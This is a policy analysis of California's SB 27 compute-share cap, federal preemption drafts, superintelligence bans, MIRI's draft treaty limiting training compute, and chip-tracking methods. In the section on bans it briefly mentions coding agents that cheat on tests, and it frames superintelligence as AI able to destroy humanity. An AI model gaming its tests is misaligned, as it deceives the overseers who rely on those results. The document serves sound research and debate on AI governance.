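Evidence from early 2026 shows that AI was doing a large share of the work at some AI companies, but it is much less clear how much this sped up their research. In January, Anthropic told *Fortune* that AI wrote 70 to 90 percent of its code. The next month, its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a survey of 16 staff members, who estimated how much the model raised their productivity. Their estimates ranged from 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent, or a doubling. None thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

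Controlled experiments have found smaller effects. In 2025 the evaluator METR randomly assigned experienced programmers to do some tasks with AI and others without it. They took 19 percent longer with AI but believed it had made them 20 percent faster. METR repeated the exercise with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that returning participants took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less. The margin of error for both estimates included no effect. METR thought the estimates probably understated the time saved, because many programmers now refused to do certain tasks without AI.

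Much more capable models have since replaced the ones in these studies, so AI's contribution is probably larger now. The 2025 result is still a reason for caution about SB 27's monthly reports, which would rely partly on employees' estimates of how much AI helps them. A small experiment like METR's would improve the reports, if companies could find enough staff willing to work without AI.

AI can also write a large share of the code while speeding up research only modestly. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which researchers spend 40 writing code and 60 running experiments and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding five times faster, the project takes 68 days, so it is about 1.5 times as fast. Much of the remaining time depends on how many experiments the company can run at once, and the cap would restrict that number.

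### What a 50 percent cap would do

The effect of a cap depends on what a company does with the chips it can no longer use for research. In an example with invented numbers, a company has 1,000 units of compute, uses 70 percent of them for frontier research, and must cut that share to 50 percent.

| What the company does | Research | Everything else | Total in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
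| Moves chips to customers and safety work | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Finds no other use for the chips | 300 | 300 | 600 |
| Keeps all its research and buys more chips | 700 | 700 | 1,400 |

If the company moves 200 units to other work, its research compute falls by 29 percent. If it has no other work for them, and the law counts only compute in use, research compute has to fall by 57 percent to equal the amount used for everything else. The company would try hard to avoid that, perhaps by cutting prices or giving away more free use, so the cap might also make AI cheaper for the public.

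The last row shows the main weakness of a cap by share. The company can do as much research as before if it can afford enough chips for other purposes. Even if it buys no more than it had planned, growth will undo the cut. If its total compute doubles every year, half of the total will exceed the original 700 units after about six months. The company would still have less research compute than it would without the cap, but the cap wouldn't stop that amount from growing.

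A cap by share also affects companies unevenly. A rival that already uses 45 percent for research would not have to change anything, but a start-up that spends $1.2 billion a year on research and has hardly any customers would have to cut its research drastically or find much more other work for its chips. That seems hard to justify if the two companies' models are equally dangerous.

### What counts as an operation

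The cap also depends on how companies measure compute. SB 27 counts operations, and Lifland and colleagues object that the bill lets each developer choose how to measure them.

AI chips can work with more or less precise numbers. A number stored in 16 bits is more precise than one stored in 4 bits, but a chip can do more operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Companies often train models at higher precision and run the finished models for customers at lower precision, because small rounding errors do less harm when running a model than when training it.

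A second example, with invented numbers, is a company that uses 60 of its 100 identical chips for research and 40 for customers. Each chip does one unit of work per hour at 16 bits, two at 8 bits and four at 4 bits.

| Method of counting | Research | Customers | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of chip use | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Operations, with research at 16 bits and customers at 8 | 60 | 80 | 43% |
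| Operations, with research at 16 bits and customers at 4 | 60 | 160 | 27% |

The company would break a 50 percent cap by the first method and comply easily by the third, without reassigning any chips. It could also choose whether to count the operations its chips could theoretically do or those they actually do. Chips that serve customers often spend much of their time fetching data from memory. If the research chips reached 40 percent of their capacity and the customer chips 10 percent, both at 16 bits, research would account for 86 percent of actual operations, so a company that wanted to look compliant would count theoretical operations instead.

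According to Lifland and colleagues, developers with a wider mix of chips have more room for this, because they can also choose which chips to assign to research. The law could prescribe one method for everybody, such as weighting each hour of chip use by the market price of renting that chip. Falling prices are a problem for a fixed dollar threshold, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act, but they have little effect on a share, because they reduce both the research figure and the total.

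Even with a uniform method, it would be unclear what counts as research. The monthly reports separate risk mitigation from research and development, but a training run that makes a model better at following instructions could plausibly be either, and companies would have a strong reason to call it risk mitigation.

### Objections from people who want the bill to pass

Most of the detailed criticism so far comes from the bill's supporters. Lifland and colleagues write for the AI Futures Project, want to slow AI development, and have advised the Secure AI Project on the bill. They think SB 27 might gain "quite optimistically, a year or so" of extra time. They like combining the cap and the lag because the cap would slow research immediately, while the lag would have more effect once AI has fully automated research.

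Lifland and colleagues are most concerned that models trained with less than 10^25 operations are exempt. Training methods keep improving, so a new model below the line can outperform an older one above it. Suppose a company's largest model took 4 × 10^25 operations, and six months later the same performance takes a quarter of the compute. Under a six-month lag, the company could train a new model just below 10^25 and use it for research at once, instead of waiting for the large one. The exemption would matter less if the large model had taken much more compute or methods were improving more slowly, but Lifland and colleagues think progress is probably already fast enough to make it a problem. They want legislators to remove or revise the exemption.

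The exemption could also weaken the cap if research on small models doesn't count toward it. Because the $1 billion test counts only spending on models above 10^25, a company might escape the definition by shifting enough work to smaller models.

They also worry that the bill will come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, sees a 50% chance that AI will surpass the best human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the limits would start. His co-authors' estimates fall later in 2027. These forecasters have thought about the question for a long time, and if they are roughly right, a delay of a few months in the legislature would remove much of the bill's benefit.

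Verification would start even later, because independent evaluators would not have to check the monthly reports until 18 months after the cap begins. Until then, the state would have no power to audit the reports itself. Outsiders can estimate a company's total compute from its chip purchases and the electricity its data centres use. But they can't tell from a power bill whether chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and the cap depends entirely on that distinction. Legislators could close most of the 18-month gap by giving the state audit powers from the first day, even if a permanent system of evaluators takes longer. Becker says the cost of independent evaluation is still unknown.

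A company might also move the restricted work elsewhere. A start-up could buy access to a large developer's newest model and use it for AI research with no lag, without adding to the developer's research share. If the start-up then sold its findings back to the developer, the limits would achieve little. Lawmakers could count research that a company commissions from others, but an informal exchange between a developer and a start-up it has invested in would be much harder to catch.

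Lifland and colleagues think the definition of the lag is good but somewhat vague. As with Anthropic's voluntary wait, safety work done with a new model might also speed up training, and someone would have to decide whether the improvement was "material".

This list is useful but one-sided, because people who want AI to slow down have little reason to examine the downsides of a slowdown. Delaying dangerous capabilities by a year might also delay new medicines by as long.

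### What the industry might object to

Early reactions from people in the industry were friendlier than one might expect. Mowshowitz reports that two OpenAI employees, Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao, welcomed SB 27 and the ASSURE Act, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind hoped Google would support them, though all three were expressing personal views. Microsoft calls for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research in a white paper described by Newsweek. This position is close to SB 27's purpose but doesn't commit the company to a cap on compute.

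The clearest reservation in Mowshowitz's collection comes from Roon, a pseudonymous researcher long associated with OpenAI, who supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about fractional compute caps. The uneven effects illustrated above are one good reason to share that worry. A limit on total research compute would treat a start-up and a large company more equally, but it would again be difficult to choose one number for a field in which compute grows every year.

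Companies could also object that monthly reports would let rivals see where a company is putting its resources. A sudden rise in research compute might reveal a major training run months before the model's release. California could reduce this problem by publishing some figures late or in broad ranges, while giving officials the exact numbers.

Foreign competition is a harder objection to answer. A developer in China with no business in California could still use all its compute for research. Supporters can answer that the leading American companies are ahead and so have some time to use for safety work, but their lead is only a matter of months, and a year's delay could use it up. How serious the objection is therefore depends on whether national and international limits would follow California's, which Lifland and colleagues hope the extra time would make possible.

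Mowshowitz endorses the bill, but says he would have rejected one like it a year ago for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks AI research is speeding up so fast that the risk is worth taking. His fear was reasonable, because the Office of Emergency Services would have to judge four times a year how quickly a whole industry should move, and few people are qualified to do that.

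### One state or the whole country

People who want Congress to override state AI laws have an unusually strong case against SB 27. A disclosure law in one state adds some paperwork elsewhere, but a cap on a company's compute would also restrict research in its Texas data centres. If New York set a lower cap, companies operating in both states would have to follow New York's, and the strictest legislature would decide the pace of research nationwide. California also lacks the federal government's intelligence about foreign AI programmes.

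Two federal drafts would decide the matter at the national level. The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would block state laws on AI development for three years, and SB 27 closely fits that description. If Congress passed the draft in June 2027, California's cap could be in force for about two months, and its independent evaluators would not start work in October 2028 as scheduled.

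Senate negotiators have worked on a draft that offers more in return. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions. In Kaplow's terms it is a standard, whereas SB 27's cap would be a rule once it had a number. The Senate version could be stronger if a capable regulator used the power to block models, but neither that power nor the duty of care would necessarily limit how fast a company does research before it has a product to release.

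Attorney General Rob Bonta, who also sponsors SB 27, said he was "not holding my breath" for Congress to pass such legislation. A national rule would cover more companies and put them all under the same limits. That is the best argument for passing one, but it gives Congress little reason to cancel California's limits for three years without replacing them.

Even if Congress does nothing, companies could ask a court to strike down SB 27 for interfering with commerce between states. That challenge has been harder to win since 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers in other states raise pigs whose meat is sold in California. But the pork law regulated a product sold in the state, while SB 27 would also cover models that a company never sells.

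### Banning the outcome instead

Other lawmakers want to ban the outcome they fear rather than limit the computing power used to reach it. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would also ban an outcome. In California, a separate package of bills includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

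A ban of this kind is easier to explain to voters than a cap on a percentage of compute. It also has no exemption for efficient models, so a company could not avoid it by training a smaller, equally capable model. But a court or regulator would have to recognise what the ban forbids.

Superintelligence usually means AI that greatly outperforms people at virtually every intellectual task. To apply that definition, an official would have to choose the tasks, the people to compare the system with, and the margin that counts as "greatly". This is awkward because current models have uneven abilities. They can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet still miscount coffee mugs in a picture. Suppose a future system beats the best experts in 17 of 20 fields, including AI research, but does badly in three that depend on vision. It might not meet the definition even though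 it could design a successor that does.

"Human control" is no easier to define. Most AI companies would already be violating a ban as broad as the AI Kill Switch Act's definition of lost control, which covers even a coding agent that cheats on a test. A narrower ban, such as one on systems that nobody can shut down, would apply only when it was too late to enforce.

If AI already writes most of a company's code, its models are in some sense already improving their successors. A moratorium on "self-improving AI" would therefore have to specify how much human involvement is enough. If it required a person to approve each change, a company could have one engineer approve thousands a day.

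A ban could still work in principle. Courts often apply vague words, and the department in the Sanders–Casar bill could publish tests and judge borderline cases as it learned more. Timing is a more serious problem, because a developer may not know what a model can do until it has trained it. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the bill's supporters believe, a fine afterwards would be of little use. An enforceable ban would therefore have to stop companies well before they built what it prohibits, at a point measurable in advance. Some advocates of a ban have concluded that the law should limit the total compute used to train a model.

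## Capping training worldwide: a draft treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed text for a limit on total training compute is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has 15 articles, each with a commentary. The treaty would stop large training runs everywhere until people know how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades. The United States and China would lead the coalition of countries that joined. No government has taken up the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it doesn't exist.

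The draft treaty defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so if a developer trains a model above the compute limits without permission, the coalition presumes that the developer is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors then have to count the operations used in training instead of judging how capable the system is.

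### The three limits

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. People could keep using existing larger models, but improving one could take no more than 10^23 further operations. A run above 10^22 would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

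These limits are far below those in current law. The table compares them with some known models and shows how many H100s, an Nvidia AI chip from 2022, it would take to finish each run in 30 days. It uses the paper's assumption that an H100 runs at half its top speed on 8-bit numbers, or about 0.99 × 10^15 operations a second.

| Limit or model | Training operations | H100s needed for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
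| Draft treaty: approval needed | 10^22 | 4 |
| Draft treaty: banned | 10^24 | 390 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 1,170 |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 5 × 10^24 | 1,950 |
| EU threshold for systemic risk | 10^25 | 3,900 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 39,000 |

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the treaty's proposed compute limit, and the largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and they wanted a margin in case training methods improved.

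The draft treaty also specifies how to count the operations in a training run, which California's SB 27 leaves to companies. A run's total is either the actual number of operations or the equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher.

### Sixteen chips

To enforce a cap on training, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, place it in a declared facility and register it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.

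The authors chose 16 partly because of how long such a cluster would take to reach the limits:

16 × 0.99 × 10^15 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second

10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 63 million seconds, or 2 years

Somebody with 16 unregistered chips would therefore need about a week to do a run that requires approval, but two years to break the ban. Larger hidden clusters are the bigger worry. Scher and colleagues think that investigators could probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. With 100 H100s, which would cost about $3 million, a small company could reach 10^24 operations and break the ban in 117 days, and inspectors might well miss a cluster of that size.

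Such a model would have used about a hundredth as much compute as today's largest, so it would probably be much less capable. New chips are also easier to track than old ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine needed to produce them. Under the draft, inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory, and countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy any.

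### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but they propose limiting training compute because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, though the link weakens as training methods improve.

The treaty proposal uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. The compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If the two effects multiply, the largest runs become 15 times more effective each year. A cap would remove the fivefold growth but leave the threefold gain from efficiency. Effectiveness would then double about 1.6 times a year instead of 3.9, so a cap alone would more than halve the pace of progress without stopping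 it.

The next table shows how a threefold yearly gain would weaken a fixed cap, and how far the 16-chip limit would have to fall to compensate.

| Years after the cap starts | A run of 10^24 operations matches a starting-year run of | Largest unregistered cluster that offsets the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 0.6 |
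| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 0.2 |

At this rate, a training run within the cap could, after a little over four years, match what a run of 10^26 operations achieves at the start. By the third year, a single H100 would be powerful enough to need registration. The draft is 13 months old, so on the same assumption its cap has in effect loosened more than threefold since publication.

The threefold figure is uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, or 2.7-fold a year, and finds that gains depend heavily on scale. For tiny models trained with 10^16 operations, the gain may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold a year. Algorithmic progress might therefore weaken a low cap more slowly than the frontier figures suggest, although a run of 10^24 operations is still far larger than the runs for those tiny models.

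The same paper attributes 72 percent of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) to one change, the move from an older design to the transformer, which nearly all leading models now use. A regulator can't predict from an annual average when the next such jump will come. These estimates also cover years when people did nearly all the research, so the current rate may be higher.

### Banning research and watching researchers

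The technical body could respond by lowering the limits. Its director could lower them immediately for 30 days, but the United States and China would both have to agree to keep them lower after that. Inspectors can't register every gaming computer, so the draft also bans the research that would make lower limits necessary. The ban covers research on better ways to train general-purpose models, training methods that spread work across scattered sites, and faster or more efficient AI chips. Countries could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. Work on specific uses, such as drug discovery, could continue.

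An agency in each country would stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, while about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

A large state could monitor 5,000 people. But a new training method may be only a few pages of mathematics, and the paper acknowledges that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice. The ban would also raise constitutional problems in the United States. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such secrecy rules violate free speech.

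A more urgent gap is that the draft lets people go on running existing models. In August 2025, when it was written, those models seemed unlikely to contribute much to building superintelligence. That judgement now looks wrong. SB 27 exists because AI does a growing share of AI research, and a company could ask a permitted model to do prohibited work. The draft acknowledges that, once models can do this work, a treaty has to control how people run them as well as how they train them.

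### Inspections, strikes and withdrawal

Registered data centres would be monitored continuously, with inspectors, cameras, power meters and repeat runs of declared work to check the declarations. If the technical body couldn't verify what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The draft allows "challenge inspections" of suspected secret sites, with access within 24 hours and a limit of 20 inspections a year in any country. Whistleblowers could get asylum.

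A challenge inspection needs the consent of every member of the Executive Council, which starts with only the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own secret site. The council also decides by consensus whether a country has broken the treaty, so it could not find either of them in violation without that country's agreement. The draft relies instead on each power's intelligence services to detect cheating by the other.

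A country that found a violation would normally try diplomacy and sanctions first. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project by hacking, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, including in a country that never signed. It would have to publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat ended. Other members would agree not to retaliate.

A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking machines. It could still face an attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. A government might refuse to join because these terms are much harsher than those of most treaties.

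| Question | The draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Countries that join, which must control everyone in their territory; others could face sanctions or attack |
| What triggers the duty? | Training above 10^22 operations, or having a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s |
| What must they do, and by when? | Ban runs above 10^24 operations; get approval for those above 10^22; register clusters within 120 days; stop prohibited research |
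| How can an outsider check? | On-site monitoring, intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers; challenge inspections if the United States and China both agree |
| What follows a breach? | Sanctions, loss of chips, sabotage or military strikes |
| Do the technical means exist today? | Yes for finding and inspecting large data centres; doubtful for clusters below 1,000 chips; no for tamper-resistant meters on chips |

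Unlike SB 27, the draft specifies its main numbers, though it describes them as guesses. It leaves other essentials to annexes that nobody has written, including an exact definition of an AI chip and the details of monitoring chip factories.

### What the arms-control precedents show

The paper cites a precedent for almost every article of the draft treaty, but notes that precedent shows that a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that its writers are not well versed in international law.

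The precedents show that rivals sometimes accept numerical limits below what they already have. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the leading naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships. The 1991 START treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than 4,000 nuclear warheads, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the treaty's first few years.

Nuclear test treaties also show how much depends on verification. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground tests at 150 kilotons, but the treaty took effect only in 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to verify compliance. A training run is harder to detect than an underground explosion, which shakes the ground, because training looks much like any other heavy use of computers.

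The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all built weapons outside it. Scher and colleagues think a single such failure with superintelligence could be fatal. Their draft treaty takes its challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The convention's rule is much stronger than the draft's, but no country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

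The precedents cited for military action are the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. In each case, stronger countries attacked a weaker one that had no nuclear weapons, so these precedents don't show what would happen if China found a secret American data centre or the United States found a secret Chinese one.

### What inspectors could use

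In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips by how close they are to use. The ratings are one computer engineer's reading of published work, so secret projects may be further along.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Inspecting data centres, metering their electricity, reading cloud companies' billing records, export controls |
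| Needs engineering but no basic research | A registry of chips, locating chips by signal delay, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and lacks working prototypes | Tamper-resistant counters of operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, off-switches built into chips |
| Only proposed | Chips that start a large training run only after several governments approve it |

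Most of what a treaty needs is in the third row. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's firmware could tamper with them. Proper meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so Ansari expects the most important controls to take at least six to eight years. By then, between about 2032 and 2036, chipmaking may have spread to too many countries for anyone to impose these controls.

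That would take too long for a treaty that gives countries 120 days to register their chips. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on the first row, and they want chips kept in registered buildings, which inspectors can visit. They think engineers could retrofit the chips with better controls in one or two years once the chips were being tracked.

Some of the simpler checks are also less reliable than they sound. Software can recognise AI training from a computer's power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy when the owner cooperates, but nobody has properly tested it against an owner who disguises the work. The treaty proposal also includes connecting registered chips with slow cables, so that they could run models but not train them. However, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections, and in one project the computers exchanged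 results only every 38 minutes. The draft would ban further research on such methods, but those already published would remain available.

A developer could also cheat by splitting a training run into smaller ones. BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, which a developer could in theory disguise as 58 runs of 10^22, the level at which the draft starts to require approval. The runs would count as one under the draft, but inspectors would first have to notice that they belonged together.

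Ansari thinks hardware controls would be secure enough, even if they could be defeated, as long as cheating cost a company more than complying and a government that tampered with its chips left evidence. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly uses seals that a country can't break without leaving a trace. But chips are harder to guard than uranium because they aren't radioactive, so border guards can't detect them with a sensor. And once a developer has trained a model, anyone with access can copy it.

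### Chip tracking in American law

Congress is close to requiring one small piece of this. The Chip Security Act would make exporters of advanced AI chips use some method to verify that the chips haven't been smuggled to countries such as China. It is now part of the annual defence bill, which Bloomberg expects Congress to pass within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). On 9 December 2026 the bill was due to go to the House Rules Committee before final votes in both chambers (Techkoll, *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina*, 2026).

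*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose the method, such as periodic inspections or signals from the chip. Rehman objects that the inspections need not be random or at short notice, so the people being inspected could move incriminating items off-site before the inspectors arrive.

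The signal method estimates how far away a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message from a trusted server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away, so it can't be in mainland China. A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be busy. Ansari reports an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of under $1 million over several years.

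*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) says developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. In March, the chip industry's association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, that it could meet the requirements. Foster said the company never put this in writing.

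Opponents, including the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, argue that tracking would add security weaknesses and wouldn't work reliably at scale. Supporters reply that the bill can't be read as requiring a kill switch or a lock that disables chips outside permitted locations (CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*). Leaving out those controls makes the bill easier to accept but limits its use to a treaty. It would help officials find exported chips but not learn what the chips were doing, and it wouldn't cover data centres in the United States.

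### A total ban, no cap or a looser one

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that building superintelligence with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. If that is right, safer companies and better national laws are not enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before someone else did. They say even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify a worldwide halt. In a 2023 survey, 38 percent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more.

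A risk of that size would justify great sacrifices for a treaty that worked, but it is a weaker reason to adopt one that a superpower could evade, especially if enforcing it might start a war. The treaty's supporters have to show that it would remove more danger than it added, and the draft doesn't include that comparison.

Sceptics doubt that a worldwide cap on training could work. Milton Mueller says that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would mean controlling computing in general. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position. Sara Hooker calls fixed compute thresholds shortsighted because the relationship between compute and risk keeps changing. The 16-chip arithmetic supports both objections over a period of years, but it is less damaging to the cap in the short term because the most capable models still need tens of thousands of chips, which are hard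 to hide.

Others think a working treaty would do harm. It would delay useful AI, and governments could misuse the power to monitor computers and researchers. Countries that import their chips would also depend on the few that make them. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan carries some risk of authoritarian abuse, but argue that superintelligence could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology. This argument will convince only readers who already expect superintelligence fairly soon.

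Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, suggests in his essay *Keep the Future Human* a cap of 10^27 operations for training, a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and 10^20 operations a second for running a model. If the largest training runs start from 10^26 operations and keep growing fivefold a year, they would reach the training cap in about 17 months, so no company would have to give up a model it already has. That makes the cap easier to accept, but it would do nothing about dangerous models that appear before training runs reach it.

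Aguirre's second limit, 10^20 operations a second, addresses the gap in MIRI's draft. That is the full output of about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, so a company with more chips than that couldn't use them all to run one system. But AI companies already run many copies of a model that work together, and an inspector would have to decide when those copies count as one system.

Other proposals would let development continue under conditions. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development until experts and policymakers were confident that it could continue safely. Rebecca Scholefield and colleagues have since proposed a "conditional" treaty, under which developers above a compute threshold would undergo audits and a network of government institutes could halt work that posed unacceptable risks.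 A government that doubts MIRI's forecasts could sign this more easily, since work would stop only if the auditors found a problem. But the auditors would have to recognise a dangerous model in time, using the same imperfect tests that AI companies use for their own thresholds.
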